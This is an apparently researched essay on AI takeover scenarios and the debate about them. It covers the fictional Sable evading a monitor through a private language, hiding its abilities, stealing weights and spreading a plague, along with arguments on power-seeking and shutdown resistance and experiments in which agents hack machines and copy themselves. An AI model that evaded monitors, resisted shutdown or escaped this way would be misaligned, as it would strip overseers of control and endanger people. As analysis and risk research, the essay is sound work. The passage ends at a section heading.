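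In the scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarized by SuperSummary, a company called Galvanic has just finished training an AI called Sable. Unlike earlier systems, Sable has a long-term memory, does most of its thinking in long lists of numbers that people cannot read, and thinks better the more computer chips it uses at once, as if thousands of brains could share their memories.

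Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to solve a set of very hard mathematical problems. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that, at a hundred thoughts a second on each chip, Sable has more than a trillion thoughts. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

As a precaution, Galvanic has trained Sable not to plan an escape or improve itself, and has checked its methods on earlier models. A smaller AI also monitors Sable for forbidden thoughts. But Sable invents so many new ways of thinking during its long run that it ends up with something like a private language, and the smaller AI does not detect it when Sable starts to think about escape in this language.

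Galvanic doesn't intend to release the full Sable, so Sable has to get out indirectly. Because Galvanic will train it further on its answers to the problems, Sable solves them in a way that will strengthen its new aims in later versions. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention. The weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public has the same aims.

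Customers and companies start to use that version. The copies with the least supervision find one another and cooperate. Some steal the original weights from Galvanic, and others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers. Together they set up a large instance of Sable that nobody is watching and that Galvanic can no longer switch off. Sable gathers more money and computing power. It recruits people, including some who believe it is their boyfriend. It starts building robot factories and biological laboratories, sabotages Galvanic's rivals, and breaks back into Galvanic to make sure that the next model will also cooperate with it.

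At this stage Sable needs people alive to keep the power stations and data centres running. It also has its own alignment problem, because a more intelligent successor might not share its aims, so it postpones becoming a superintelligence. MIRI expects such caution in general. In *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, its staff write that such a system would give nobody cause for concern until it was confident of winning.

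Sable's solution is a disease that feels like a light cold and, a month later, causes an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People desperate for treatments give Sable enormous amounts of computing power to find them. Firms replace lost workers with AI and robots, which they hardly monitor. The virus keeps changing, so the world stays dependent on Sable. Eventually Sable learns how to improve itself without losing its aims and becomes a superintelligence. It may then kill people directly or expand its industry until the waste heat boils the oceans.

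People therefore lose mainly by cooperating with Sable. It is smarter than they are from early on, but for most of the story it relies on theft, rented computers, hired help and people's gratitude.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They note that each choice in a story may look plausible, but any particular chain of choices is unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to foresee than the path, because many paths lead to the same end. If so, the argument for the outcome has to come from the rest of the book, and the story can only illustrate it.

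They also made the story slow on purpose. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable would then have become superintelligent at once, and the story would have skipped its whole middle. They consider this version entirely plausible, and point out that the world learned of the atomic bomb in a single morning, but they thought readers would find it harder to believe.

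### What reviewers made of Sable

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the book impressive and said he would recommend it to ordinary people. But he disliked the Sable story and compared it to bad science fiction. He had worked on *AI 2027*, a rival scenario from the same year, in which several AI systems improve over years and businesses gradually put a misaligned one in charge because it is useful. He estimates the chance of disaster at below 25%.

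His main complaint is about the chips, because he knew of no technique like the one that makes Sable so much cleverer overnight. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares had invented it to get the sudden jump they needed. He says that if they think such a technique is likely, they should defend that view, because it is what separates them from people with more moderate worries.

AI in Context, a video series made by 80,000 Hours, partly answered him with a 40-minute film that retells the story. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the producers' changes. The film's Sable reasons in words, as today's models do. It runs as many separate copies rather than one vast mind, and it retrains itself directly instead of influencing Galvanic's training. The producers also left out the long-term memory and the repeated waves of the pandemic. They wanted to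 show that scaled-up versions of existing technology might be enough for such a scenario. The film's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists research on parts of the plot, including models that resist shutdown or recognise when they are being tested, and several critiques of the book.

The retelling shows that the plot works without the invented technique, which somewhat weakens that part of Alexander's complaint. It doesn't answer his larger question of why one AI should go from harmless to dangerous too quickly for anyone to notice, when developers would normally test many weaker versions first. Yudkowsky and Soares call their version slow, but Alexander finds it far too fast. In his own scenario people get some warning, which they may use well or badly, while Galvanic gets almost none.

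Alexander also objects to the escape itself. Around 2005, he recalls, sceptics said that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or to a factory, and writers answered with ingenious ways for a machine to get out. Now companies connect their AI systems to everything and investors pay for automated factories, so he thinks the only sensible reply is "lol". He believes that Yudkowsky and Soares included Sable's hacking and plague because they felt it had to earn power that people would have given it anyway. This objection is strong, and it applies even more to Barrat's mice and Bostrom's gatekeepers.

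Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the whole method. They say anyone would expect a book with this title to be full of evidence, but it contains parables, analogies and one long piece of fiction. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the question. Still, no observation could refute the Sable story, because its authors can always say that real events would take another path. The objection is weaker against the book's other chapters, which make claims about how training works.

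Others largely agreed with the conclusion. The reviewer in *Book Review* would only add "probably" before "dies". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that the book's literary qualities don't matter, only whether its claim is correct.

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider two ways the world could prepare. Governments could make laboratories check their orders for dangerous DNA, and engineers could make the internet much more secure. They say both would help a little, but a superintelligence would find some other way, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots to build its own laboratory. They argue that any channel it can use to do good can also be used to do harm, and conclude that people can stop it only before anyone builds it.

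The reply is convincing for a full superintelligence, but Sable is not one for most of the story. It has to steal money, rent computers and order supplies while it can still be beaten, and better security could catch it at that stage. The reply is therefore less convincing for this slow story than for a faster one, which the book leaves out.

### A superintelligence with no need for slaves

Barrat returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, which came out on the same day as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The Busy Child in his first book was a secret machine in a sealed room, but now he was writing about generative AI, which produces text and pictures. Companies had already sold it to millions of people. In a 2023 preface to the first book, he had written that he was frightened, partly because companies had released such systems with so little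 control.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock does not believe in the doom scenarios. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, he makes fun of the idea that a machine would have to conquer us. He imagines a moderately clever AI working out what it would want human servants to do: build power stations, make chips, dig up rare minerals, install cameras everywhere, connect their weapons to AI, and believe that all this was their own idea. Stock points out that people are already doing all of this, so a superintelligence would have no reason to enslave them and little reason to get rid of them.

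He adds that machines and people would hardly compete for land, because AI would prefer the cold vacuum of space. That preference is doubtful, because many data centres use water for cooling and a vacuum makes it harder for a computer to shed heat.

Stock then describes how an AI could kill everyone if it wanted to. It would wait a hundred years while people let it run their transport, power, food and homes and forgot how to live without it. Then it would turn itself off. He thinks 95% of people would die within months. The survivors wouldn't attack the machines, because they would have no idea what had happened. Later the AI would start up again, find its equipment almost untouched and hunt down anyone who was left.

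The restart is the weak point of the scenario, because something has to switch everything back on after years in which nobody has repaired the power lines or the robots. But the killing would already be over by then. It requires only that people depend completely on one system and that the system stops, which could happen through a fault as well as a plan.

### The books side by side

| Book | Starting ability | Way out | Use of the internet | End state | Needs superintelligence? | Needs a network? |
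|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick, *March of the Machines* (1997) | Below human, but rising | None; people hand over work and weapons | Not essential | Machines rule and people no longer matter | It needs machines cleverer than people | No |
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* (2013) | Improves itself from below human level in days | Persuades or tricks its guards | Hides copies, seizes power and water supplies | Extinction | Yes | Yes |
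| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Can improve itself with human help | Persuades its keepers or finds a flaw | Gathers computing power, information and money | Extinction, by attack or as a side effect | Yes | Very useful, though people could act for it |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | Excels only at programming AI | None in the main story; it manipulates a keeper in the retelling | Its owners sell films and spread news | World government by its owners, or by Prometheus | Yes | Yes, but only its owners are online |
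| Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | Roughly human | Gains internet access | Hides copies, builds a botnet, steals and blackmails | Permanent loss of control, with or without extinction | Not for the early steps | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Beyond human in some fields | Shapes its successors, which Galvanic releases | Steals its weights and money, rents computers, recruits people | Extinction | Only at the end | Yes |
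| Stock, *Generation AI* (2026) | Superintelligence that runs everything | None; people install it everywhere | Controls daily life, then stops | Nearly everyone dies in the collapse | Mostly needs human dependence | Yes |

Warwick's and Stock's scenarios, like Tegmark's main story, do not involve an escape. Proof that no AI could break out of a laboratory would therefore answer only some of these books. The other books usually describe the theft, the hired help and the stolen computers quite concretely. Their scenarios depend on superintelligence mainly for the last step, from great power to the end of humanity, where the details become vague or involve technology that nobody has built.

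Like the films, the books borrow from one another, so they are not independent predictions. Barrat interviewed Yudkowsky and quotes Bostrom, and both Barrat and Tegmark build on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

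## Why some writers take the scenario seriously, and the objections

The scenarios in the books differ so much that a flaw in one hardly affects the others. Most of them depend on the same short argument, though, and philosophers have spent more than a decade writing it out and attacking it. In outline:

1. An AI system could be extremely capable and still have almost any goal, including one its makers would reject.
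2. Developers will build some capable systems with such goals and put them to use.
3. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to gain resources.
4. An AI system can copy itself, so a network gives it both places to hide and machines to act through.
5. A large advantage in ability becomes power over people.

Together these premises would make a takeover possible, but they don't show how likely it is.

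### Clever machines with strange goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He thinks intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions on two perpendicular axes. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. It could become brilliant at robotics or politics if either helped it count. He thinks engineers would find a goal like this easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

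Many people first object that a truly intelligent being would notice that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom has two answers. The first draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so a machine could know every fact about ethics and still only want to count. The second is that even if Hume was wrong, and moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, a system might be superb at planning and lack that understanding. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives a more everyday example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A program built to lose at chess will not realise, as it gets cleverer, that it ought to be trying to win.

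This is convincing as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't establish what is common. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) quotes his central line, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Pinker correctly concludes that a clever machine need not want to dominate us. Bostrom, whose thesis is nearly the same, also correctly concludes that it need not want to spare us. Pinker's objection refutes the premise of films in which a computer becomes ambitious as soon as it becomes intelligent, but it doesn't cover a machine that takes control because control is useful for some other purpose.

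Torres also answers the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres points out that a heat-seeking missile has no feelings but still follows its target.

### Whether people would build it badly

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, accepts that a powerful machine with a bad goal would be dangerous, but denies that competent people would build one. In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell described a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Since it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, it has a reason to disable its off switch. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He has since proposed systems that plan every action to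 meet an objective while obeying built-in limits, which he calls guardrails.

Engineers have a mixed record of getting AI systems to do what they intend. Although he is sceptical about AI takeover, Thorstad (2026) collects some of their mistakes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another team wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so the system stood the red brick on its end. In a third case, the reward was sound but the agent still learned the wrong lesson. It had learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers moved it to a place full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

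Thorstad thinks these examples prove little about advanced systems, because the agents were so simple. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was a fast cure, then put Russell's idea to it. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He is probably right that a system trained on so much human writing is unlikely to misread an instruction that badly. But refusing an obviously immoral plan is weak evidence of what an agent would do many hours into a difficult task. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that a system can understand morality without acting on it.

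The takeover argument depends on a system having a goal much worse than a slightly wrong one. For example, the system might hardly mind if humanity loses control, or might want something else so much that it would accept that loss to get it. Thorstad's example of a harmless unintended goal is a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. Torres suggests that getting a machine's values 90% right may not be enough, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. This comparison assumes what it is meant to show, that a small error in values is enough to cause failure. People's values differ a good deal, and most of us manage to live together.

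LeCun's reply also covers only careful developers, and a few careless ones are enough for the premise to hold. Carlsmith compares the market to one for tables. If people want tables and manufacturers can make only flammable ones, they will make flammable tables. He expects less responsible companies to use risky systems first and others to follow so as not to fall behind. He lists testing, lawsuits, regulation and the developers' own fear of harm as counterweights. He also thinks it may turn out not to be "that hard" to train away most dangerous tendencies, and he gave the premise less than an even chance of being true.

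### Reasons to keep running

In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He expected advanced systems of almost any design to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives. Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that most adults file a tax return because not filing would wreck their other plans, though nobody has a drive to file one.

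Bostrom's own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine with the goal of counting sand would have a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, even if it placed no value on its own existence, because it could not count while unplugged. It would also have a reason to seek money, which could buy more sensors, and to resist retraining, which could change its goal so that it stopped counting sand.

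Thorstad accepts that power is useful for most goals, but he separates three claims that the usual wording combines: that power would help an agent, that the agent will therefore pursue it, and that the agent will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him with many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The evidence mostly supports the first claim, but a takeover requires the third.

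Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, relies on counting. In a simplified version, a robot can either switch itself off or walk to one of three places and stay there. Each of these four outcomes gets a random score, and the robot chooses solely by those scores. Being off has the highest score a quarter of the time, so three out of four such robots will avoid it. With 99 places to go, 99 out of 100 will. This happens without any survival instinct, because being off is a single outcome while being on leads to many.

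Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the "off" state with a sleep from which the robot never wakes. While asleep, the robot can move between many harmless inner states, such as counting different sheep. If there are 97 of these states and only three places to walk to, the same reasoning implies that 97 out of 100 robots will go to sleep. Either engineers can make AI safe by adding harmless inner states, or the number of available outcomes is a poor guide to what a real system will do. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer. Developers also don't assign a real system's preferences at random, since they train it towards some goals and away from others.

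A partial defence comes from Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, who treats power as the range of outcomes, and odds of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves that, on several definitions of this kind, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But many positions have no such ranking. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two offers:

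- It can strike out one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely.
- It can pick one outcome to have a 3 in 12 chance, while the other nine have 1 in 12 each.

An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes should take the first offer, which guarantees success, while the second succeeds 11 times in 12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should take the second offer, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Nobody can say which offer gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants.

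The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome, because almost every goal is easier to achieve from that position. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts a good deal about a system with a real chance of controlling everything, but fairly little about one that has strong rivals and would take great risks by seeking more power. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

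*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that builds on the convergence thesis, concedes to another critic, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that knowing the direction of a motive without its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems about right. Nearly every goal that lies in the future gives a system some reason to stay switched on, but whether that reason outweighs everything else the system cares about depends on the system, and no theorem has settled that.

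### Copies on a network

Unlike an escaped prisoner, a program can be in many places at once. Bostrom concludes that a software agent able to make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any one of them. The agent only needs something to keep pursuing its goal, so a copy that lets its operators switch it off without a struggle has not necessarily given anything up.

An AI could use the internet to hide, as in Ord's sketch of an AI that hides thousands of copies of itself. It could also use the internet to gain influence over the bank accounts, factories and people connected to it. The copies may also work together better than a human group, since they share a goal and can exchange information faster.

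These advantages have drawbacks that people who make the argument tend to leave out. Somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity each copy uses, every copy gives administrators another chance to notice something strange, and defenders can use the same network to warn each other. The largest models may also be too big to spread this way, which experiments can test. An air gap keeps a system off the internet for as long as it holds, but the system can still influence the people who read its answers.

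### From ability to power

Like Bostrom, writers often support the last premise by pointing to human dominance over other animals. Carlsmith compares humans with chimpanzees but also questions the comparison. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. An uneducated human alone in a forest might well do worse than a chimpanzee, which suggests that tools, culture and large groups matter as much as intelligence. People also choose how to train AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

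Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, attack this premise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world, and argue that people control that power. A new method has to become a product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which took decades with electricity. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further. Before anybody trusts an AI system with an important job, it will have to prove reliable in less important ones, so its faults should appear while they can do little harm. Engineers can also restrict each system's permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs.

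Carlsmith replies that a patient system would pass this probation by behaving well for years, much as MIRI expects, so a clean record would prove little. But the system would need long-lasting aims, and every copy would have to hide them from everyone without a single slip. That is more plausible for a superintelligence than for the erratic agents of 2026.

A second reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe power that people hand over, but a system that breaks into a computer takes power nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face, and a cautious customer could not have prevented the break-in by delaying a purchase. Still, access to some servers is far from control of a country, and most of what stands between the two is institutions that do change slowly.

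Their strongest argument is that if AI improves gradually, early failures will lead to recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements. Carlsmith partly agrees. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that most people decided against human cloning. He worries most about rapid progress, especially if AI systems do much of the research themselves, because the world would then have less time to learn from each failure. Tarsney's result also depends on the speed of progress. If progress is slow, any one system will be surrounded by rivals, and the thesis about power-seeking predicts least in that situation. A sudden lead would put near-absolute power within a system's reach.

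### The computer with no hands

Some people accept all of this but still feel safe because a computer has no arms or legs. The online post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* attributes similar objections to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the economics writer Noah Smith and Michael Shermer, who founded the magazine *Skeptic*. Defenders of the scenario, including Barrat, used to answer that an AI might design microscopic machines. The post argues that this answer is unnecessary because ordinary drones, robots, cyberweapons and biological weapons would be enough if a brilliant strategist directed them.

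The title refers to a real computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while technicians saw normal readings on their screens. In the post's scenario, a hostile AI advises the company that built it and gives such good advice that nobody wants to turn it off. It secretly spreads to rival laboratories and encourages every country to automate its factories and army. Throughout, people see false information on their screens. Like Sable, the AI still needs human workers, and according to the post, replacing them is harder than killing people.

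*Memetic Judo #2*, a post about how to argue with people who make this objection, gives a shorter answer. It compares the AI to a dictator, who invades a country by giving orders. An AI could likewise act through people who work for pay, believe in its cause, fear exposure or don't know that their employer is a machine. The post deliberately assumes an AI with expert human skills rather than a superintelligence. Carlsmith lists much the same ways an AI could get people to work for it, and adds that it could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling things people want.

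The comparison with dictators is only partly right, because a dictator inherits an army, a police force and a population used to obeying, while an escaped AI would have to build a following from nothing and hide what it was. That is difficult, but con artists and criminal gangs do it on a smaller scale, and many of them never meet the people they direct. Software can therefore affect the physical world, but the objection is still a reason to doubt how quickly an AI could do so, because hiring people and building robots takes time and leaves traces.

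*Stuxnet, not Skynet* compares humanity with the Aztecs, who lost to a small Spanish force with better weapons and more resistance to disease. Tens of thousands of local allies fought beside the Spanish, so the history supports the point about human helpers better than the point about weapons.

One commenter on the post raised the good objection that if the AI needs robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, governments can keep people in control of those and need not worry about intelligence as such. The post also assumes a hostile and vastly superhuman AI without addressing whether one will exist. Another commenter, who lives in China and depends on the internet for nearly everything, thought that cutting people off from communications, water and money would do terrible damage even without robots.

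### Carlsmith's calculation

To estimate how likely his version of the argument is to be right, Carlsmith gave each of its six premises a percentage, assuming the earlier premises were true. The premises cover the years up to 2070 and concern systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power (such as science or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, gave his own percentages in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

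| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 90% |
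| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 80% |
| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |

Carlsmith's final estimate is about 5% and Lifland's is 30%. They give the same figures on the first and last lines and differ on the other four. Lifland's figure is at least twice Carlsmith's only on the line about permanent loss of power, but the four moderate differences together make Lifland's total six times as large.

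Some of Carlsmith's figures affect his total more than others. If the chance that safe versions are much harder to build were 80% rather than 40%, the total would double to about 10%. If it were 10%, as an admirer of LeCun might say, the total would fall to 1.3%. Someone certain that people can build these systems would replace the first 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. Raising the last figure to 100% moves the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

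Critics complain that multiplying the probabilities of many steps pushes the final estimate down. People dislike writing 98% or 99% because it seems arrogant, so they write 90% even for steps they don't really doubt, and the product of many such figures is small. People also tend to treat the steps as more independent than they are, although the later ones would look much more likely once AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that.

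Lifland also objects that splitting the danger into steps makes readers picture one AI system and ask whether it will take over, when humanity is safe only if no developer ever releases one that does. To use invented numbers, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be 64%. Lifland would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which such a release can no longer happen. Carlsmith replied that a question about reaching a good future would cover too much else, including human misuse of obedient AI and disasters unrelated to AI.

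Estimating the total directly has its own bias, because people picturing a single vivid story can overlook how many things must go right for the machine. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He says his figure may be too high, because most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI and because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. There is no record of past AI takeovers to check the calculation against, so it is best read as a way to find out where two people disagree.

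### Which premises can be tested

No experiment could refute the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns what is possible. A hundred well-behaved models would show only that good behaviour is achievable. Researchers can test whether training produces goals that nobody intended, and the tomato agent is one of many small cases in which it clearly did. It is harder to determine whether this problem gets worse or better as systems become more capable. Measurements on a series of models can show a trend, but extending it to a superintelligence is still a guess.

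Researchers can also partly test the idea that agents will protect themselves. They can give a model a task, announce a shutdown and leave the off switch within its reach. If the model interferes with the switch, that shows the motive can operate in a real system, but not that the model would harm people to gain more power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) singles out a related claim about situational awareness. Situational awareness matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's probation because a system that can recognise a test may pass it without being safe.

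The claim that an AI's abilities could give it lasting power over humanity rests almost entirely on argument. Researchers can measure how well a model hacks or persuades, but they cannot test a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, so writers rely on analogies to chimpanzees and conquistadors. Predictions about how governments would react also rest largely on argument, and will until there are more incidents to learn from. The premise that an AI can copy itself is the easiest to check, because researchers can see whether a working copy appears on a second machine.

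## Experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves across networks

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves across networks. A working copy consists of the model's weights, software that runs them, and a harness, which is the program that gives the model its instructions and lets it use tools. The experiments differ mainly in how much of this the agent had to install without help and how hard the researchers made it to get into the second machine.

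METR, a research group then called ARC Evals, published the first well-known tests in 2023. It built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave them twelve tasks that an AI system might face when operating on its own. The tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet and setting up an open-weight model on a server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. METR used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and cope with obstacles that nobody prepared it for. These failures don't show how current models would perform, but researchers still use the term.

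### The claim that two models had crossed a red line

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models could already replicate themselves. Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat* describes how they gave each model a Linux command line and told it to copy itself. The model had to find its own files, adapt and copy them, start the copy and check that it answered. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. (The B stands for billions of parameters, or weights.) At least once, a model tried to fix a problem by restarting the computer, which shut down the model too.

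In 2025 the group tested 32 systems, ten times each. Eleven produced a separate running copy, including one with only 14 billion parameters. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of how often a system succeeds. One that succeeds five times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

The task drew more criticism than the statistics. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* called the task "rather trivial" because the model only had to copy itself to another file system, in roughly 30 steps of a kind that language models do well. In a discussion with the same title as the paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critic described the task as moving a working installation to another folder on the same computer "with a bit of tinkering". The critic pointed out that an ordinary computer virus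 could carry a language model with it, and that people could call this self-replicating AI too.

The critics were right that this was far from an escape. The models didn't have to break into anything, find a machine powerful enough to run them or hide from an administrator. But Pan's group at Fudan had also shown that the results depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported no such ability, while Pan's group got weaker models to copy themselves by giving them a better starting strategy. When a developer reports that its model cannot replicate, the reason may be the harness rather than the model.

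### Measuring the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, broke a realistic escape into parts and measured each one. Its benchmark, RepliBench (2025), has 86 tasks in 20 families. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues grouped the tasks into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

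The models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the website of a company that rents it out. They were much worse at installing themselves on it and staying there, and identity checks often stopped them. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because a model that fails 93 times in 100 meets it, and a real escaped system might get caught on its first failure. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet but were "improving rapidly".

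RepliBench can show which part of self-replication is hardest, but UK AISI says that success on every part would not guarantee success from beginning to end. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time finishes without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Palisade set up machines running web applications with known kinds of security flaw. An agent had to find the flaw, break in, collect login details, and install a model along with the harness and its own instructions. The copy could then attack the next machine.

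Within a year, the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models, with Opus 4.6, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, with GPT-5.4. Both models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 33% of attempts, running on a single A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A slightly older Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters succeeded in only 6% to 19%.

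In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Each hop took about 50 minutes. Removing those copies would have required cooperation from authorities in four countries.

Palisade had deliberately made the targets weak, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses. Each target also needed a chip large enough to run the copy, which the average web server lacks. The rise from 6% to 81% is therefore good evidence that agents are getting better at this exercise, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a well-run company. Palisade also gave the agents the goal of copying themselves. The Hugging Face break-in that July suggests that agents may enter machines uninvited,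 but not that they would try to stay there. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using such agents.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow reported a prototype worm that runs an open-weight model on the computers it has infected and uses the model to work out how to infect others. Ordinary worms use attacks written in advance, so they can't infect machines on which those attacks don't work. This worm devises an attack for each machine it finds. Because its model runs on infected computers, it doesn't depend on an account that a company could close.

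In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark announced that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here" (Clark, 2026), a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The researchers kept the worm in an isolated network, where it spread across a cluster of machines with powerful graphics chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that they also withheld some details to make the worm harder to misuse. This makes their results harder for outsiders to check.

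### A forecast about the whole internet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" within a year, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*. The Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) gives his range as six to twelve months and his damage estimate as hundreds of billions of dollars.

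John Thickstun's objection that the smartest models need massive data centres applies to almost every escape scenario. The largest models fill a terabyte or more of memory. The owners of machines with that much memory want to know who is using them, and could switch off an escaped system.

On 12 October, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). It argues that an AI worm could do without expensive chips by running a small model on cheap household devices, which their owners rarely update or inspect. Zhou and Freeman work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They tested parts of this idea in four experiments.

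### Fifteen television boxes

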